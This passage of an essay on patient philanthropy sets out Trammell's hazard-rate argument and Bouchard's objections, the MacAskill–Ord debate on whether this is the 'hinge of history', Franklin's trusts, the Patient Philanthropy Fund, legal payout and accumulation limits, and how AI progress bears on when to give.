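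In Trammell's argument, a hazard rate has the same effect as impatience. A donor who expects to lose 0.5% of the fund each year must subtract that from the gain from waiting, and waiting gains nothing if the hazard rate exceeds other people's impatience. The table shows how long a donor must wait to do more good than a gift to today's poorest would. It uses Trammell's 4.4% and 2% and assumes that the poorest live on a hundredth of a rich-country investor's income.

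| Value of an extra dollar when income doubles | Wait with no hazard | Wait with a 0.5% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 50% | 200 years | 250 years |
| Falls to 35% | 520 years | 830 years |
| Falls to 25% | 2,700 years | Waiting never wins |

Gwern's figure of 99% per century amounts to about 4.5% a year, and at that rate waiting does worse than giving now in every row. The historical dispute is therefore about whether a well-designed charity faces an annual rate near 0.5% or one several times higher.

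Trammell argues that uncertainty about the hazard rate favours waiting. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% a year, an average of 0.5%. A fund has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years at 0.1% and almost none at 0.9%, so its overall chance is about 18%. If the rate were certainly 0.5%, the chance would be 0.7%. Uncertainty helps because a rate below the average raises the chance of long-run survival far more than a rate equally far above it lowers that chance. The effect is much smaller over 200 years, when the chance is 49% with the uncertain rate and 37% with the certain one.

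The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the probability the donor assigns to the low rate. Very few institutions have kept to their aims for 1,000 years, so there is little historical evidence for a 50% chance that the rate is 0.1%.

Trammell makes the same argument about investment returns, where it is weaker. An even chance of earning 0% or 10% a year for a century multiplies money by about 6,900 on average, while a certain 5% multiplies it by only 131. But Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a donor who gets the high return will have so much money that each extra dollar may do less good. If the good done rises with the logarithm of the sum, so that every doubling adds the same amount of good, the certain 5% comes out slightly ahead. Trammell said that his model allows for diminishing returns, and that they may set in slowly. Lempel agreed that they matter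 little while a fund is small relative to the problem it addresses. Trammell also conceded that a gift made today might have uncertain effects that compound, in which case uncertainty would favour giving now in the same way.

### Bouchard's objections

The debate resumed in December 2025, when Bouchard (2025) posted *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good.

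Yarrow Bouchard's first objection is that poor people would rather have the money now. A foundation that invests $10 billion at 7% has $8.68 trillion after a century. If it gives the $10 billion to poor people today and they invest it in the same index fund, they end up with the same amount. If they spend it on food and medicine instead, that presumably helps them more. Bouchard asked whether poor people would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it on their behalf for 20 years.

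The other objection is that saving a life may cost far more in the future. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so $10 billion would save at least 1,818,000 lives today. If the poorest countries are as rich in 2126 as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and $8.68 trillion would save only 1,157,000.

Trammell replied that the first objection assumes what his argument disputes. People prefer money now, he said, partly because they are impatient and partly because they care less about their descendants than about themselves. He thinks donors should do what is best for both generations, "which is to be more patient than they prefer". Another commenter added that recipients would spend much of the money themselves, so less of it would reach the people alive in 100 years. This answers the claim that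 the two options are equivalent, but it leaves open whether a donor may overrule people who are poor today for the sake of others who will probably be richer.

On the cost of saving lives, Trammell said that giving now could be better than waiting 100 years, and that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better still. Bouchard's own figures support this. The cost per life rises by about 7.5% a year during the century of catching up, slightly faster than the fund grows. If the cost then rises by 2% a year, in line with incomes, the fund can save more lives than a gift made today within another ten years, or in a little over 20 with a 0.5% hazard rate. But if investments return 5% instead of 7%, the donor has to wait about 180 years in total, even with no hazard.

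Bouchard answered that a technical point like this cannot settle whether to set up such a fund. Bouchard argued that governments would almost certainly outlaw patient foundations if they grew as large as the theory implies, and that nobody can rigorously justify a hazard rate of 0.5% over one ten times higher or lower. When an argument reaches a number like that, Bouchard would rather stop it, or at least slow it down. Trammell said he had speculated about such matters at length and thought they probably did not outweigh his central point about impatience, though he added that they might.

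## Whether now is the time to spend, 2011 to 2026

A patient donor still has to decide when to stop waiting. If money can do far more good in this decade than in later ones, the donor should spend it now, even if the investments are doing well. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the present age was unusual in roughly this way. In the second volume of *On What Matters*, published in 2011, he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He claimed, with little argument, that science had given humanity the power to transform itself and its surroundings, and that if people acted wisely for the next few centuries, they would survive the most dangerous period in their history and could then spread through the galaxy.

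William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, tested the claim in a forum essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and then in a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He defines the influentialness of a time as how much good a donor can expect to do by spending a given sum directly at that time. This depends on what the donor knows as well as what is at stake, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all later history but had no way of knowing it does not count as influential.

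People who think we live at the hinge of history usually cite one of two dangers. Some think that humanity can now destroy itself, with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and will be safer once it has grown wiser or settled other planets. Others expect a new technology, most likely artificial intelligence that surpasses people, to let whoever controls it lock in their values permanently.

### MacAskill's case against the hinge

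MacAskill starts from base rates. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. Its expected future is then about a million centuries, and the chance that this one is the most influential is one in a million. Counting only the first tenth of those centuries raises the chance to one in 100,000. In his paper, he counts people instead. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

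These are prior probabilities, held before looking at any particular evidence. Only very strong evidence can overcome a low prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill gives a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance a factor of about 3, and notes that 100 counts as decisive. Moving from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10,000. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology are nearly that strong, especially since people easily overrate their own times. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si called his own time "the one moment in ten thousand ages" when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states.

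MacAskill also argues that, because knowledge has improved so much in the past, we should expect people after us to spend money better than we can. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had never heard of most threats to humanity's survival. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. Knowledge has kept improving, even since 1970, and large gaps remain.

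MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in ways that support Parfit's view. Everyone lives on one planet, and today's donors hold a larger share of all wealth than they would in a civilisation spread across the stars. The world economy is also growing by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth brings new technologies quickly, so a decisive one may arrive soon. He considers this the best argument that we live at the hinge of history, but thinks it applies to the next few centuries about as well as to this one. In the essay he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, and called those figures very unstable.

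### Ord and Shulman on early centuries

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord said that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on his prior, and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Ord argued that extinction and a permanent fixing of values can each happen only once, and that either would rule out later turning points. Early centuries should therefore get a higher prior probability of containing a turning point than late ones.

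Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has not happened in n periods has a 1 in (n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. But about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, so counting lives instead of centuries raises the chance to about 5%. The table applies the same evidence to each starting point.

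| Prior probability | After a Bayes factor of 3 | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (MacAskill, all centuries) | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, first tenth) | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,002 (Ord, counting centuries) | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting lives) | 14% | 84% |

MacAskill replied that Ord had changed the question, because Ord's figures give the chance of a pivotal event this century, which people alive now might be unable to influence. He also objected that the rule depends on when one starts counting and, taken literally, implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have got this far without such an event. Ord admitted that this counted against the rule but kept his weaker claim that the probability should fall over time. He added that MacAskill's method wrongly implies that extinction in the next century is almost impossible.

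Mogensen (2022) similarly objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity will survive to fill the galaxy, whereas Parfit's concern was that it might not. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out with the 7.7 billion people now alive. Each of them then has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is still small, but it is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

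Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on the essay, added that each donor's share of the world's resources shrinks as the population grows. He thought 1960 might well have been a better time than the present for one more altruist to work on humanity's survival, because hardly anyone else was doing it. The necessary knowledge was already available, since Alan Turing and others had discussed the possibility of machines that outthink people. MacAskill conceded that he had overstated how little people knew. This weakens his argument from learning, because later donors know more but also find that others have taken the best opportunities. Shulman noted that investing can still be the better choice when influence falls over time, if the investments grow faster than the influence falls.

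### Trammell on timing

A donor can therefore ignore most of MacAskill's million centuries. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that spending now is justified if this century is the most important of the next ten or so, since a fund is unlikely to survive much longer. If each of the ten starts with a 10% chance of being the most important, evidence with a Bayes factor of only 10 raises this century's chance to 53%.

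That makes spending now much easier to defend than it is on MacAskill's figures. It also fits poorly with Trammell's argument that uncertainty about the hazard rate favours waiting. Trammell's argument gives significant weight to the chance that the fund outlasts those ten centuries.

Even a donor who is sure of living in a pivotal age may do better to invest first. Trammell said that if the next 400 years were all equally influential, he would still invest and spend in something like year 350. Suppose investments gain 2% a year after allowing for the rising cost of doing good. With Trammell's annual hazard rate of 0.5%, waiting 350 years multiplies the expected good by about 180. Ord has estimated the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk continued in later centuries, the chance of catastrophe before year 350 would be 47%, and including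 it would reduce the multiple to about 94.

The 2% is the weak point, because Trammell derived a gain of that kind from the cost of making people better off, and the cost of preventing a catastrophe may behave differently. Money that arrives in year 350 cannot stop a disaster in year 50, and the first researchers in a neglected field may each achieve far more than the thousandth. If good opportunities disappear faster than the fund grows, the donor should spend near the start of the pivotal age.

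Trammell also argued that interest rates should already reflect any danger that people widely recognise. If everyone sees a 1% yearly risk of extinction, lenders will want about one percentage point more interest, because they may not live to collect. The extra interest compensates a waiting donor for the same risk, so the donor still gains from other people's impatience.

This has little historical support. Trammell thought that interest rates had risen in the Second World War, but in the United States the Federal Reserve held long-term government bond yields at about 2.5%. He accepted that rates had not risen much in the Cuban missile crisis and suggested that people had not known how great the danger was. But many believers in the hinge think that others are underestimating the danger now too, and if almost nobody else has noticed it, investors earn nothing extra for bearing it.

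### Franklin's £2,000 at the founding

Trammell cited John Adams as someone who thought he was living at a decisive moment and may have been right. Adams wrote that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". MacAskill's essay lists the founding of the United States among the candidates for history's most influential times. Franklin was a delegate to the 1787 convention that wrote the Constitution, and he added the codicil to his will two years later. Nobody can test whether his £2,000 would have had more influence if spent at once, so any answer is an inference.

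The sum was larger relative to the American economy than it would ever be again. Economic historians estimate national output in 1790 at roughly $190 million, and by 1990 it was more than 31,000 times as large, before adjusting for inflation. Counting the first payouts, Boston's fund grew about 4,400-fold and Philadelphia's 2,000-fold or a little more. Relative to the economy, Boston's fund shrank to about a seventh of its original size and Philadelphia's to about a fifteenth. Trammell argues that a patient donor gains by waiting in a political contest because investments usually outgrow the economy, but these two funds grew more slowly.

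Franklin could also have given the £2,000 to the abolition movement. He was president of Pennsylvania's abolition society, and in February 1790 he signed its petition asking Congress to act against slavery. The society could have spent the money on pamphlets, lawyers and schools. Bringing emancipation forward even slightly would have been worth far more than a trade school and part of a science museum. But Congress rejected the petition, and £2,000 would hardly have changed the minds of the southern members. Trammell makes a similar point about the Cuban missile crisis, when a few leaders made the decisions and money could have done little. The £2,000 would probably not have hastened emancipation, but the benefit if it had would have been so large that abolition was at least plausibly the better use of the money.

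MacAskill might not call such a gift spending. He counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment, and Mogensen complains that he never says where investment stops. A gift that won converts to abolition could therefore count as either spending or investment.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021 with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Trammell helped develop the idea and joined its four-person management committee, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). Founders Pledge calls it an "emergency fund for humanity". The committee invests the money until it sees an exceptional opportunity to protect the long-term future, and it may wait centuries. Trammell expected the fund to do the most good after "either a really sharp spike in need or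 a fall in funding".

He had already applied such a test strictly in 2020, when he told Wiblin and colleagues that patient donors should probably keep waiting despite COVID-19. He expected most of the damage to come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay for that kind of emergency. He wanted patient money to go to crises with unusually lasting effects, or to be held until there was enough of it to make a real difference.

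For now the fund is a special trust inside Founders Pledge's British charity. It will become a separate charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. The fund depends on new donors to reach either threshold, because turning $1 million into $10 million in ten years would require a return of about 26% a year. At 7% a year, $1 million would take 68 years to reach $100 million.

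It also makes small grants to build experience and a track record. Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* puts these at less than 1% of the fund each year, or under $10,000 on the original $1 million. One went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on British policy towards extreme risks from AI and biotechnology. Another paid for analysis of nuclear security funding after the MacArthur Foundation, a major donor, left the field. Trammell had described this kind of fall in funding, but the fund was so new that it was easier for it to study the gap than to fill it.

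The journalist Sigal Samuel used Franklin's story to introduce the fund to a wider public. Her 2021 Vox article, *A charity that won’t pay out for centuries?*, opens with the French mathematician who joked about Franklin and with Franklin's two gifts of £1,000. It repeats the doubtful story that the joke was hostile, and describes the money as invested for 100 years. Unlike Franklin's loan funds, the new fund holds back nearly all of its money.

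Samuel also reported the criticism that it is wrong to neglect poverty and disease today. Founders Pledge itself sees plenty of uses for money now. In its accounts for the fund's first full year, it had 49 recommendations that could productively absorb up to $2.3 billion (Founders Pledge, 2022). Bouchard adds that nobody needs a special fund for emergencies, because donors can hold their own money and existing foundations can change course. But donors die, and foundations can lose interest, as the MacArthur case shows. Shulman thought the chance of a very large donor dropping out was an important reason for others to save.

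### Whether the law allows it

The United States and Britain restrict patient philanthropy but do not ban it outright. Bouchard reports that the philosopher David Thorstad considers it illegal in most Western democracies, which is too broad a claim for these two countries. In 1960, a Massachusetts court enforced Franklin's 200-year plan by refusing to end his trust early.

American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a donor could avoid this by setting up a trust, but federal tax law generally applies the same rule to charitable trusts whose donors took a tax deduction. The rule slows growth a great deal but doesn't stop it. Klausner (2003) describes a model foundation that starts with $1,000, earns 10% a year, and spends 1% on administration and 5% on grants. By its 50th year it has just over $5,000, compared with about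 $65,000 if it had made no grants.

Community foundations, which pool gifts from many local donors, are exempt from the payout rule. The Minneapolis Foundation runs a fund that will make no grants for 50 years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pay It Forward Fund Sends Wrong Message to Donors* objects that charitable needs are urgent now and that investment managers will collect fees throughout.

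In 1800, the British Parliament responded to Peter Thellusson's will by limiting how long a trust could accumulate income. Under the current law for England and Wales, passed in 2009, a new charitable trust can normally accumulate income for only 21 years or for the founder's lifetime. The limit covers dividends and interest but not rises in the price of shares, so a fund can still grow. Founders Pledge expected such rules to matter. Its January 2020 proposal, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, asked first for help from experts in trust, charity and investment law.

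### Rapid progress in AI

AI could shorten the time in which a gift can make a difference. In December 2025 Bouchard said that one reason not to wait a century is that new technology might end poverty by then, and asked, without answering, what a patient donor has to assume about AI. A gain of 2% a year from waiting comes to 22% over a decade, so an 18% chance that the best opportunities disappear in that time would cancel it. A donor who takes Ord's or Parfit's worries seriously, and expects AI to make them pressing soon, could easily put the chance higher.

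The same progress could make investments much more valuable, which favours holding them for a while. Some donors are already counting on those gains. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, increased a pledge to $1 billion, "banking on an AI windfall", according to an August 2026 Chronicle of Philanthropy headline listed in Founders Pledge's *Latest news*.
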